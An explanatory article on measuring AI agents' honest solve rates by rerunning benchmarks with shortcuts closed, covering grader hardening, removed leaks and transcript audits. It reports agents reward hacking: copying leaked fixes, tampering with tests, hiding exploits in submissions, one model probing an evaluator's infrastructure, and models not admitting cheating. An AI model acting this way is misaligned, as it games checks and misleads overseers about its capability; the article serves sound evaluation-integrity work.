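# Clean-condition baselines: measuring what a model can solve without shortcuts

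## What a clean-condition baseline measures

A clean-condition baseline measures how often an AI model solves a task honestly when cheating earns nothing. Evaluators need this baseline because models sometimes earn marks on tests of programming or research skill without doing the work, for example by copying a leaked answer or altering the grading program. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. The score then doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. To find out, an evaluator can rerun the same model on the same task with the cheat removed and compare the two results.

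Comparing a model's test scores with a clean-condition baseline helps in judging its capability, because a model can pass by cheating whether it is highly skilled or has no skill at all. The comparison also helps in understanding why models cheat, because a model that cheats when it is stuck can get the same score as one that cheats on tasks it could easily solve.

### Agents, graders and shortcuts

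Most of these systems are agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the model submits its work or runs out of budget. A task consists of written instructions, the files and tools the agent starts with, and a grader, the program that scores the submission. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Runs of the same model on the same task can differ because the model generates text partly at random, so evaluators repeat runs and report rates.

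In an invented example, a task asks an agent to write a function that converts a written duration such as "2h 15m" into seconds. The grader calls the function on forty strings and passes it if all forty results match a list of expected answers. The list was accidentally left in a folder the agent can open. In one run, the agent writes a parser that extracts the hours and minutes and handles awkward inputs such as "1.5h" or a missing space. In another, it opens the list, copies the forty answers into a lookup table and submits that. The grader passes both submissions.

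The lookup table is a shortcut, which is a way to get credit for a task without doing the work the designer meant it to require. Because the definition depends on the designer's purpose, an agent can take a shortcut without breaking any explicit rule. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point about software repair, where reading a project's files is a normal part of the job but reading a reference solution left among them changes what the score measures.

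### The missing observation

Suppose an evaluator runs the agent 100 times on the duration task. In 60 runs the agent copies the list. In the other 40 it writes a parser, and 10 of the parsers pass. How likely is this agent to write a working parser?

The 40 honest attempts give direct evidence of whether the agent can write a passing parser. In the other 60, the agent never submitted a parser, so nobody can observe whether one would have passed. A transcript may contain a half-written parser, but the agent abandoned it when it copied the list. More runs of the same kind do not help, because each new run that takes a shortcut is also missing a parser to test.

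What can fill the gap is a second set of runs under a changed setup. The open condition is the task as run with the shortcut available. The clean condition is the same task, with the same model and the same budget, after the evaluator has removed the shortcut or hardened the grader so that the shortcut earns nothing. For the duration task, moving the list to a machine the agent cannot reach would do. Two rates describe the model's behaviour on a given task:

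- The shortcut rate, *s*, is the share of open-condition runs in which the model takes the shortcut.
- The honest solve rate, *p*, is the probability that one run in the clean condition solves the task legitimately.

Both depend on the model and the setup as much as on the task. A stronger model, or the same model with twice the time, may have a different *p* on the same forty strings.

Shao and colleagues define a closely related quantity, the "Mislead gap", as the score a model obtains through a shortcut minus its score on the same task without that shortcut. They add that without a comparison score, an auditor can show that the model used a shortcut but not how much it inflated the result.

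### Why open runs cannot stand in for clean ones

Evaluators often have only open runs, and they have to do something with the shortcuts among them. A little algebra shows what each choice commits them to. Let *h* be the pass rate among the open runs that left the shortcut alone, and let *q* be the share of shortcut runs that would have ended in an honest solution had the shortcut been closed. If closing it makes no difference to the remaining runs, then

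*p* = (1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *q*

In the example, *s* is 0.6 and *h* is 10 out of 40, or 0.25, so *p* equals 0.10 + 0.6*q*. The open runs contain no information about *q*, so *q* could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the honest solve rate anywhere from 10% to 70%. Each of the usual ways of handling the 60 shortcut runs assumes a value of *q*.

| Treatment of the 60 shortcut runs | Resulting estimate of *p* | Value of *q* it assumes |
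|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes (the open pass rate) | 70% | 1: all would have solved the task |
| Count them as failures (honest passes out of all runs) | 10% | 0: none would have |
| Leave them out (honest passes out of runs without a shortcut) | 25% | 0.25: the same as the other runs |

Excluding the runs in which a model took a shortcut may overstate how well it can do without one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games and reported each model's "hack-free win rate", its share of wins among games in which it did not cheat. They treat this rate as a measure of the model's ability to win without cheating. That is valid only if the games in which the model cheated were, on average, no harder for it than the others. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, since for most models and games they tested, cheating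 became more common as they made the game harder. If the same holds among games at a single difficulty setting, excluding the games with cheating leaves the easier ones, and the hack-free win rate is too high.

Roth and colleagues print reasoning traces from the word-guessing game Wordle that suggest how much *q* might vary. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a single guess left, judges that it is unlikely to deduce the word, and searches the system files for a leak. That run would probably have failed anyway. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the files while it is still reading the rules, finds the solution and submits it at once. Nothing in that trace suggests the model was struggling. Leaving out the runs that find the answer file could also bias the estimate downwards, since those may be the most thorough runs and the ones that would have written the best parser.

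The same issue affects one figure in Shao and colleagues' audit. On a set of scientific research questions, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. The gap they report for those questions is the difference between these averages, 0.447, so the baseline appears to consist of runs that happened not to copy. This is the leave-out method again, with the same uncertainty about which models copy and when.

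This matters more when *s* is large, because the range of possible values for *p* is exactly *s* wide. When shortcuts are rare, an evaluator can simply adopt a convention for scoring them. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, did so for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), METR found attempted shortcuts in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts and scored the successful ones as zero. On that basis, it estimated o3's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, at about an hour and a half.

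By June 2026, the convention for counting cheating runs could determine the result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the last estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because excluding those runs left several of the long tasks with no data. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. They correspond to the three rows of the table above, and the spread between them shows how much the estimate depends on the missing observation.

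Where researchers have done the rerun, *q* has fallen strictly between 0 and 1. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model had copied published fixes on 351 programming tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them with the source of the fixes blocked.

### Infeasibility and disregard

Comparing the conditions also helps explain why the model took the shortcut. The model may have been unable to solve the task honestly (infeasibility), or it may have been able to but taken the shortcut anyway (disregard). The open condition doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because an agent that copied the list because its parser kept failing and one that copied it without trying both score forty out of forty.

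Clean runs pull them apart. If the agent's honest solve rate on the duration task came out at 12%, the formula would put *q* at about 0.03, and nearly all of the 60 shortcuts would have replaced a failure. If it came out at 60%, *q* would be about 0.83, and most of them would have replaced work that the agent could do. Intermediate values are likely in practice, and then both explanations hold for some share of the runs. (Some researchers make tasks impossible on purpose, which fixes *p* at zero in advance and leaves only the shortcut rate to measure.)

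A high honest solve rate shows that a model can solve the tasks without shortcuts, but little else. The model may still take a shortcut on a task it could solve because it wrongly predicts that it will fail, or because it interprets the instructions as allowing the shortcut. "Disregard" here includes these cases and implies nothing about intent.

### o3 on HCAST and RE-Bench

METR's work on o3 is the clearest early example of what a clean baseline could have added. The model is long out of date, but the same problem of interpretation applies to its successors. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which METR published in June 2025, compared o3's behaviour on two collections of tasks. HCAST is large and varied, and many of its tasks are scored simply as pass or fail. RE-Bench consists of AI research engineering problems, such as making GPU code run faster. METR found shortcuts in 0.7%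 of o3's HCAST runs, and found them more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench.

METR offered three possible reasons for the difference and did not settle on one. On RE-Bench, the agent could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have given the agent the idea. The RE-Bench tasks might also be harder, or the difference might be due to the scaffolds, which varied between the two collections.

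*METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces the counts for each task. In total, o3 took shortcuts in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs. (The ratio of the two rates is about 41 when calculated from these counts; METR's 43 matches the rounded percentages.) All 39 RE-Bench cases come from three tasks, at 6 of 24 runs, 12 of 28, and 21 of 21. All 8 HCAST cases come from two tasks, at 6 of 18 runs and 2 of 6. On those two HCAST tasks, o3 took shortcuts in a third of its runs, close to the RE-Bench average. This proves nothing, because the runs are few and the tasks were picked out after the fact, but it suggests looking at individual tasks before comparing whole collections. The detection methods also differed. METR's staff read every run on the three RE-Bench tasks, but on HCAST they reviewed only the runs that an AI monitor had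 flagged, and METR warns that it may have missed some.

A clean run would have tested METR's second reason, difficulty. METR could have kept o3, the RE-Bench scaffold and the budget the same and changed only the grader, so that it timed the agent's code from a process the agent could not touch and kept the reference answer out of the agent's reach. The scoring code should stay readable in such a run, so that the agent knows as much as before about what earns a good score. Because RE-Bench scores lie on a scale, METR would also have had to decide in advance what counts as solving a task. Running the HCAST tasks the same way would then have shown how often o3 solves each task in both collections without shortcuts.

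With those rates, one could compare tasks that o3 found about equally hard. If its shortcut rate was similar on RE-Bench and HCAST tasks with similar honest solve rates, difficulty would be enough to explain the gap. If o3 could solve the three RE-Bench tasks about as often as ordinary HCAST tasks but still took far more shortcuts on them, difficulty would be a poor explanation, and the visible scoring code and the scaffold would be the next explanations to examine. Clean runs would have been most valuable on the task that asks for a faster model-training script, where o3 took shortcuts in all 21 runs. Because *s* is 1 on that task, there are no honest attempts to measure, and the open runs are compatible with any honest solve rate from 0% to 100%.

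Testing METR's other two reasons would require changing the open condition. Hiding the scoring code while leaving the shortcut in place would test the effect of seeing the code. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scaffolds in *BAITBENCH*. They gave agents small data-modelling tasks with planted shortcuts, then reran two of the models on a shared scaffold instead of each developer's own. GPT-5.4's shortcut rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. These results come from different models and tasks, so they cannot rule out a scaffold effect for o3.

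After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. That counts against the idea that o3 had misread the task. But it doesn't show whether o3 could have done the task without cheating, because a model can know it is cheating and still have no honest way to succeed.

An evaluator first closes the shortcut, then checks that the altered task is still fair and that the shortcut no longer earns credit. Repeated clean runs give estimates for each task of *p* and of pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. The evaluator can then match tasks by difficulty and work out how many of the shortcuts in the open condition were taken on tasks the model could solve.

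## Closing the shortcut

Evaluators have five ways to get a clean result. They can remove whatever the model would copy from, or harden the grader so that a faked solution fails. They can replace a leaked answer with a wrong one and see whether the model still succeeds. They can also leave the shortcut available and strike out the runs that used it, or tell the model not to cheat. Removing the source or hardening the grader creates a clean condition, so those runs estimate the honest solve rate. The other three methods estimate related quantities, which can be far from the honest solve rate when the model takes many shortcuts.

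### Removing the channel

Some shortcuts depend on information that an honest solution doesn't need. SWE-bench and its successors, which test whether a model can repair real software, have this kind of leak built in. Each task gives the agent a project as it was when someone reported a bug. The developers have since fixed the bug, so the fix exists in the code's later history and on the websites that host the code.

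*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, closed both routes on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS moves the project's history to a hidden location, gives the agent a new history with a single entry, and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks five addresses belonging to the code-hosting site GitHub. CAIS warns that more powerful models may still find ways around these measures.

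Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, goes further in its version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks. It deletes all history after the original bug report and gives the agent no network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It preinstalls the software packages each project depends on and leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, typically because their tests need the network or their packages conflict.

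Blocking particular addresses can leave other routes to the same information. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install packages. It found that o3 sometimes used the package manager to install a newer release of the library it was supposed to repair and then read the newer code, which blocking GitHub alone would not have prevented.

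Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, which released SWE-Bench Pro, had the same problem when they repaired individual tasks. Their paper, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), distinguishes a route, which is one way of reaching protected information, from the channel, which is the agent's access to that information by any route. On one task, they removed the fix from the project's history, replayed an earlier agent's shortcut and confirmed that it failed. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the agent's environment, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the team deleted the copy, no agent in the next set of attempts reached the protected material, and one solved the task legitimately.

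In another repair, the team cut off the external network altogether because three models had found the same published description of a robot in different places. Each model then got three new attempts, and the only pass was a single run by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. In that run, the agent tried and failed to install a standard library for reading 3D files, so it had to write its own reader. The low pass rate may therefore reflect the lack of access to the library as well as to the published description.

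How much internet access to cut off depends on what legitimate work requires. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, but in cybersecurity evaluations it lets agents install packages and visit approved websites. Its reviewers had seen agents use the internet legitimately on those tasks, for example to read documentation. Legitimate use also makes a fall in scores harder to interpret. CAISI's *Background* page reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. An evaluator can't attribute the whole fall to lost access to answers without checking what else the models used the site for.

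Removing the channel is the best choice when the shortcut is leaked information and the evaluator can supply everything else the agent needs. It also lets the agent use its whole budget on the task, since there is nothing to copy.

### Hardening the grader

Other shortcuts work without leaked information. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in SWE-bench, where the grader runs its tests in an environment that the agent's submission can alter. A short configuration file in the submission can make every test report a pass. Deleting the project's history doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator has to change how the grader works.

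A single patch is often not enough. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them, and found 323 tasks where at least one model succeeded. (*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports 409 of 1,860. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks, so they probably counted tasks differently.) One task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed it with fake software packages, a fake display process, and a fake version of the program that reports the resolutions, so a check that catches only one of these fakes leaves the other two working.

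Zhong and colleagues therefore repair the grader repeatedly, using three language-model agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. Their hacker-fixer loop runs as follows:

1. **Precheck.** The solver tries to complete the original task honestly, up to four times. If it never passes, the team drops the task.
2. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and can read the records of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
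3. **Patch.** The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the grader to reject it.
4. **Validate.** The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited grader. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the team reverts the patch and gives the fixer the record of what went wrong.

The loop then returns to the attack step and runs for up to ten rounds. The hacker can read the grader's code, which helps it find weaknesses that a stronger model might find without seeing the code. Fixers can also share patches between tasks whose graders have code in common.

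The solver is needed because a grader that rejects everything also blocks all cheating. Zhong and colleagues accidentally showed this on KernelBench, a set of tasks that require writing fast GPU code. To save computation, they validated patches against a fixed reference solution instead of a solver. The reference did not use the standard method of submitting custom GPU code, so when the fixers blocked that method along with the exploits, validation did not catch the mistake. In the final round, every attack failed, but so did every honest submission from both test models. An additional repair restored honest pass rates to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, while the attack success rate stayed at 0%. Before hardening, 62% of Gemini's attacks based on published exploits had succeeded.

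With a solver in the loop, results were less dramatic on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied collection of command-line problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17% when it had to find its own exploits and from 50% to 39% when it had published ones to follow. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. For example, on a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that caught faked results but also rejected solutions that legitimately changed the model's objective. An evaluator who used these graders for a clean baseline could mistake an 11-point loss caused by the grader for a limit of the model being tested.

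Zeng and colleagues have largely removed this side effect. They first move grading to a separate environment and copy only the files the grader needs. Then they run the loop with three checks on each patch: a review of the change, a replay of known legitimate solutions, and a new attempt by a solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader's code. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5's attacks without hints succeeded 69.9% of the time at first, 30.1% after the separation, and 12.1% after the loop. Its honest pass rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%.

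The hardened graders were much weaker against an attacker that could read their code. Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of such attacks, down from 99.3%. A single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance left the rate at 83.3%, which supports using repeated rounds. Without the three checks, the single repair lowered the rate to 72.5%, but honest passes fell to 83.0%. For a task like those in RE-Bench, where o3 could see the scoring function, an evaluator should use the rates for attackers that can read the code.

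All these rates come from models that researchers had told to cheat. Fewer shortcuts should get through in an ordinary clean run, where the model has no such instruction, but the attack rates don't show how many. How well hardening works also depends on the benchmark's design. Wang, Li and colleagues used a similar cycle of attack and repair to cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, but they had chosen ones without fatal design flaws. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that no patch can fix, because it asks the agent to erase a file securely and the grader can't tell secure erasure from ordinary deletion.

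A hardened grader can also understate ability because the agent may still try the shortcut after it has stopped working. Suppose the evaluator of the duration task leaves the list of forty answers in the folder and grades the function on forty new strings. An agent that copies the list will fail, even if it could have written a good parser. CAISI found that failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, every model tried to guess the string on at least one task, and none succeeded. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, although the grader restores the originals before scoring. These attempts use up part of the budget the agent has for solving the task honestly.

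Hardening is therefore the method for weak tests and tampering, where there is no leak to remove. If a task has both a leaked answer and a grader that can be exploited, the evaluator should remove the answer and fix the grader.

### Planting a wrong answer

A model can also copy an answer while appearing to work it out. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on maths problems with the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to use the number while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned it. In a counterfactual test to identify responses that depended on the leak, the researchers gave the model the same problem with a wrong ID number. If it then failed, they labelled the original response a hack.

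They describe replacing the hint with a wrong one as stricter than removing it. Removing the hint tests whether the model can solve the problem, since a model that would have copied may work out the answer itself. A wrong hint tests whether the model relies on the hint when it has one, because a model that does is likely to copy the wrong answer and fail.

In an invented example, a model answers 95 of 100 problems correctly with the right hint, 60 with no hint and 25 with a wrong hint. Its clean solve rate is 60%. The 25% is its success rate when misled, and using that as the clean rate would badly underestimate the model. The 35-point difference suggests that the model copies the hint on many problems it could solve, although a wrong hint may also confuse a model that is trying to solve the problem. It helps to count how many wrong answers match the hint, since those are probably copied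 and the rest are more likely to be ordinary mistakes.

In one of their maths setups, Wang, Joshi and colleagues used a faulty grader that accepted any negative number, then rescored the responses with a corrected grader to find the hacks. Some of the trained models had learned to put a minus sign in front of the final answer while leaving their reasoning intact. The corrected grader rejects such an answer, but the rejection doesn't show whether the model would have given the right number if a minus sign had not been rewarded. Measuring how often the model solves problems without the shortcut therefore requires new runs.

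A planted answer works best when the evaluator wants to know whether particular passes depended on a leak, and when answers are short enough to fake convincingly. Planting a false answer is harder in software repair, because the fix has to look credible and the agent may test it and find that it fails. The published evidence comes from small models and artificial loopholes, so it provides little information about how often frontier agents would accept a planted answer.

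### Auditing the open runs

When runs already exist and repeating them would cost too much, the evaluator can search the transcripts for shortcuts and decide how to score the runs that contain them. CAISI did this with its past evaluations, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. Several language models reviewed each transcript. They were given a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, the run's score, and the task designers' intended solution. Each model rated its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection when the average was at least 5. Staff then checked every reported case of successful cheating by hand.

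Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report the share of CAISI's runs that succeeded through cheating. It was 0.3% on Cybench, where some agents found answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer code in 0.1% of runs and got past the tests without a real fix in 0.2%. The highest share was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specific software vulnerability but some overwhelmed the server instead. These are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases.

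CAISI suggests discarding flagged runs when violations are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. At a violation rate of 0.3%, the choice can change a pass rate by only a fraction of a percentage point. When cheating is common, the choice can change the result substantially. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was treated. The lowest figure comes from METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, and has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. In one elaborate case of cheating, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about tests it couldn't see.

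Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated can distort its measured solve rate, even when the audit is perfect. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on easy tasks, where it succeeds 80% of the time without cheating, and 100 on hard tasks, where it succeeds 20% of the time. With the shortcut closed, it would succeed in half of all runs. With the shortcut open, it cheats in 10 of the easy runs and 70 of the hard ones. Assume the audit catches every case and the remaining runs in each group succeed at the usual rate.

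| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Expected solves with the shortcut closed | 80 | 20 | 100 (50%) |
| Runs discarded for shortcuts | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Runs left | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Honest solves among the runs left | 72 | 6 | 78 (65%) |

The estimate is 65%, although the true figure is 50% and the audit made no mistakes. Discarding the flagged runs removed most of the hard ones, so easy tasks make up three quarters of the runs that remain. Scoring the 80 flagged runs as failures instead of discarding them gives 39%, and scoring them as successes gives 79%. If the agent had cheated in 70 easy runs and 10 hard ones, discarding them would have given an estimate of 35%.

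Calculating a rate for each group and averaging the two corrects the example, giving 50% again. But the correction needs some honest runs on every kind of task. It could not have fixed METR's 71-hour estimate, for example, because some of the long tasks had no honest runs left. The correction also doesn't help if, within a single task, the agent cheats mainly in the runs where it is stuck.

An audit that covers only successful runs has a selection problem of its own, because if a newer model stops cheating on a task and fails it, the task drops out of that model's figures. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs and found confirmed cheating by Claude Fable 5 on 73% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in their comparison, against 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so selection accounts for about 7 points of the difference. The team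 had not standardised network access or the availability of project histories, which may explain part of the rest.

Audits also miss some shortcuts, and each successful one they miss makes the model look more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and asked models about their conduct afterwards. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating either. AISI therefore treats its detection rates as lower bounds and reviews transcripts manually before it publishes capability results. Human reviewers can also disagree. Luo and colleagues had two of their team label 39 passing runs independently, and the two disagreed about whether five of the passes were legitimate.

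Auditing is adequate when shortcuts are rare or when the evaluator can accept a range. Counting flagged runs as failures gives an estimate of how often the model solves the task honestly while the shortcut is available. That may be the right number for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, but it will usually be lower than the honest solve rate.

### Forbidding the shortcut

The easiest method is to change the instructions. It is also the weakest of the five because the shortcut stays open, so the result depends on whether the model follows the instructions. Every model in AISI's analysis attempted to cheat on some of its cybersecurity runs. AISI defines cheating as leaving the scope of the task or doing something the rules prohibit. In one case, AISI had mistakenly set up an unsolvable task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure,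 which set off a security alert.

Rules still help if they are accurate. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench to use only the information and files provided, even though it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable, as human researchers often would. CAISI now permits that, prohibits looking up details of the vulnerability, and warns agents that they will fail if they cause the required effect by other means. After CAISI improved its prompts, its transcript reviewers raised fewer false alarms. The old rule could also have lowered the scores of obedient models, which would have given up a legitimate method that less obedient models kept using.

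An instruction can also narrow the uncertainty about the honest solve rate. If it cuts the shortcut rate on the duration task from 60% to 10%, and doesn't otherwise affect the agent's work, the range of uncertainty shrinks from 60 percentage points to 10. The evaluator still has to audit the runs to know that the shortcut rate has fallen.

An instruction is sometimes the only option, such as when honest work needs the same open internet access as the shortcut. It is also a useful addition to a hardened grader. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests and grades their work with the original tests anyway, so a model that follows the instruction doesn't waste effort on changes that can't earn credit.

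| Method | What it estimates | When to choose it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the channel | The honest solve rate | The shortcut uses leaked information that honest work doesn't need | Too high if another route stays open; too low if honest runs lose a resource they need |
| Harden the grader | The honest solve rate while the shortcut may still look available | The tests are weak or the agent can tamper with them | Too low if the grader rejects valid solutions or the agent wastes effort on the shortcut; too high if exploits survive |
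| Plant a wrong answer | The success rate despite a misleading answer | The question is whether particular passes depended on a leak | Too low, because a model may copy the wrong answer to a problem it could solve |
| Audit the open runs | The pass rate under a chosen scoring rule | The runs already exist and shortcuts are rare | Too high or too low if flagged runs are discarded; usually too low if they count as failures; missed shortcuts push it up |
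| Forbid the shortcut | The pass rate under a rule the model may ignore | The evaluator can't close the shortcut technically | Too high if the model breaks the rule unnoticed |

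## Checking that the clean condition is sound

A clean condition can go wrong in two ways. It may still leave a shortcut open, so that some runs pass without the intended work and the measured honest solve rate is too high. Or closing the shortcut may have broken the task or made it harder, so that the rate is too low. Either error also distorts the explanation of why the agent took shortcuts. Suppose the new grader for the duration task wrongly expects minutes instead of seconds. Even correct parsers then fail, and it looks as if the agent copied the list because it couldn't write a parser.

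Five checks look for these errors:

1. The reference solution passes and an empty submission fails.
2. Other solutions known to be legitimate still pass.
3. An adversarial search finds no remaining exploit.
4. A person can solve the task from its text alone.
5. The tools and documentation that the rules allow are still available.

### What each check catches

The reference solution is the designer's own correct answer, which in software repair is usually the fix the project's developers adopted. Running it takes little effort and exposes the worst failures. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran reference solutions from SWE-Bench Pro with the network switched off during grading, when some tasks in the programming language Go download software packages. On 11 tasks chosen because the reference changes the packages a project uses, the reference failed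 offline on eight, so no model could have passed those eight. In a broader sample of 120 tasks, going offline broke the reference on only one, though memory problems left the results for four tasks inconclusive.

Even when the reference solution passes, other correct solutions may still fail. Ding and colleagues made the reference solution pass on all 11 tasks by storing the packages it needs. They then graded 15 patches (sets of code changes) from various models that the benchmark had previously accepted. Six failed because they needed package versions missing from the store, and all six passed once the team added those versions. The tasks were ones likely to show the problem, so this failure rate doesn't indicate how common the problem is. In the broader sample, the grading setup changed for 59 accepted patches, and all of them still passed. With so few patches, the true loss rate could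 still be as high as about 5%.

An evaluator should therefore keep legitimate solutions that use different methods and replay them after every change to the grader. Even a good collection won't cover every legitimate solution. On one task in the grader-hardening work by Zeng and colleagues, a repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but then failed a new attempt, which relied on a file that the repaired grader no longer copied across for grading.

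The third check uses a model instructed to cheat, as in the hacker-fixer loop. Finding no exploit means little without knowing how strong the attacker was. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, set two Claude models to attack the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Sonnet 4 found an accepted patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of tasks. Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, averaged 57.8% over three runs and succeeded on 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one run. Because a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong, a narrower measure counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. The rates were then 8.2% and 21.8%. The newer model found far more by both measures, so the attacker should be at least as capable as the model under test, and it should get several tries.

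Supposed exploits need checking too, because some are correct solutions. When Rajan hid the reference solution from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of the model's 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix. A grader changed to block those 28 would reject correct work. New tests can cause the same problem. Of 105 model-written tests meant to block exploits, 65 rejected the reference solution.

The evaluator also has to test the environment that agents will use. While repairing one task, Luo and colleagues found that its settings named the reference fix in a field that their system never runs, so deleting the field would have looked like a repair but had no effect. Running agents normally in the finished environment and then auditing the transcripts can reveal leaks that inspecting the files misses.

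The fourth check matters because an open shortcut can hide a faulty task. When agents can pass the tests by copying the answer, nobody notices that the instructions omit something the tests require. A person who hasn't seen the answer will run into the omission. A model is a weaker substitute because it may fill the gap by remembering the published fix.

The evaluator should not rely on the model being measured to show that a task is solvable. Keeping only the tasks that this model solves would remove those where its honest solve rate is zero and so raise its average. If nobody has solved a repaired task, the evaluator can't yet tell whether it is hard or broken. Luo and colleagues report such tasks as sealed but not validated for reuse.

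Checking tools and documentation means trying each permitted resource from inside the agent's environment. In the robot task from the previous section, closing the network removed access to a library for reading 3D files. Scaffolds can cause similar problems. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found two scaffolds in which the agent's version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, differed from the grader's. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader crashed. Those runs count as failures, although their fixes may have been correct.

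### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2 (October 2026) is the most thorough published example of these checks among the coding benchmarks discussed here. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642 in the new version. They repaired 391 of those, and the other 251 changed only through general improvements to the grader.

Automated audits identified suspect tasks. In one, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. In another, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, since some faults show up only when a strong agent's sensible solution fails the tests. Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours deciding whether the flags from these two audits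 were correct.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Likely effect on the solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| The grader or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| The instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| The tests miss part of the required work | 1 | 33 | Too high |
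| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

By this count, 403 of the 480 affected tasks had a defect that could fail a correct solution, and 56 had one that could make the task too easy or let a wrong solution through. The original benchmark was therefore more likely to underrate an honest model on a given task than to overrate it, though the counts don't show by how much. Most of the 228 grader repairs changed which tests run or how the system reads their results, and some of the faults they fixed caused crashes or timeouts only in certain runs.

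An omission in a task's instructions can make a capable model look incapable. In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac, and the instructions said to use the name of an application's folder when no other name was readable. Two of the agent setups followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending. No setup had passed the original task, but all five systems compared passed once the instructions mentioned the ending.

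The engineers' rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour that the reference adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference achieves it. They didn't alter tests to fit the instructions, since that would change what the benchmark measures. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

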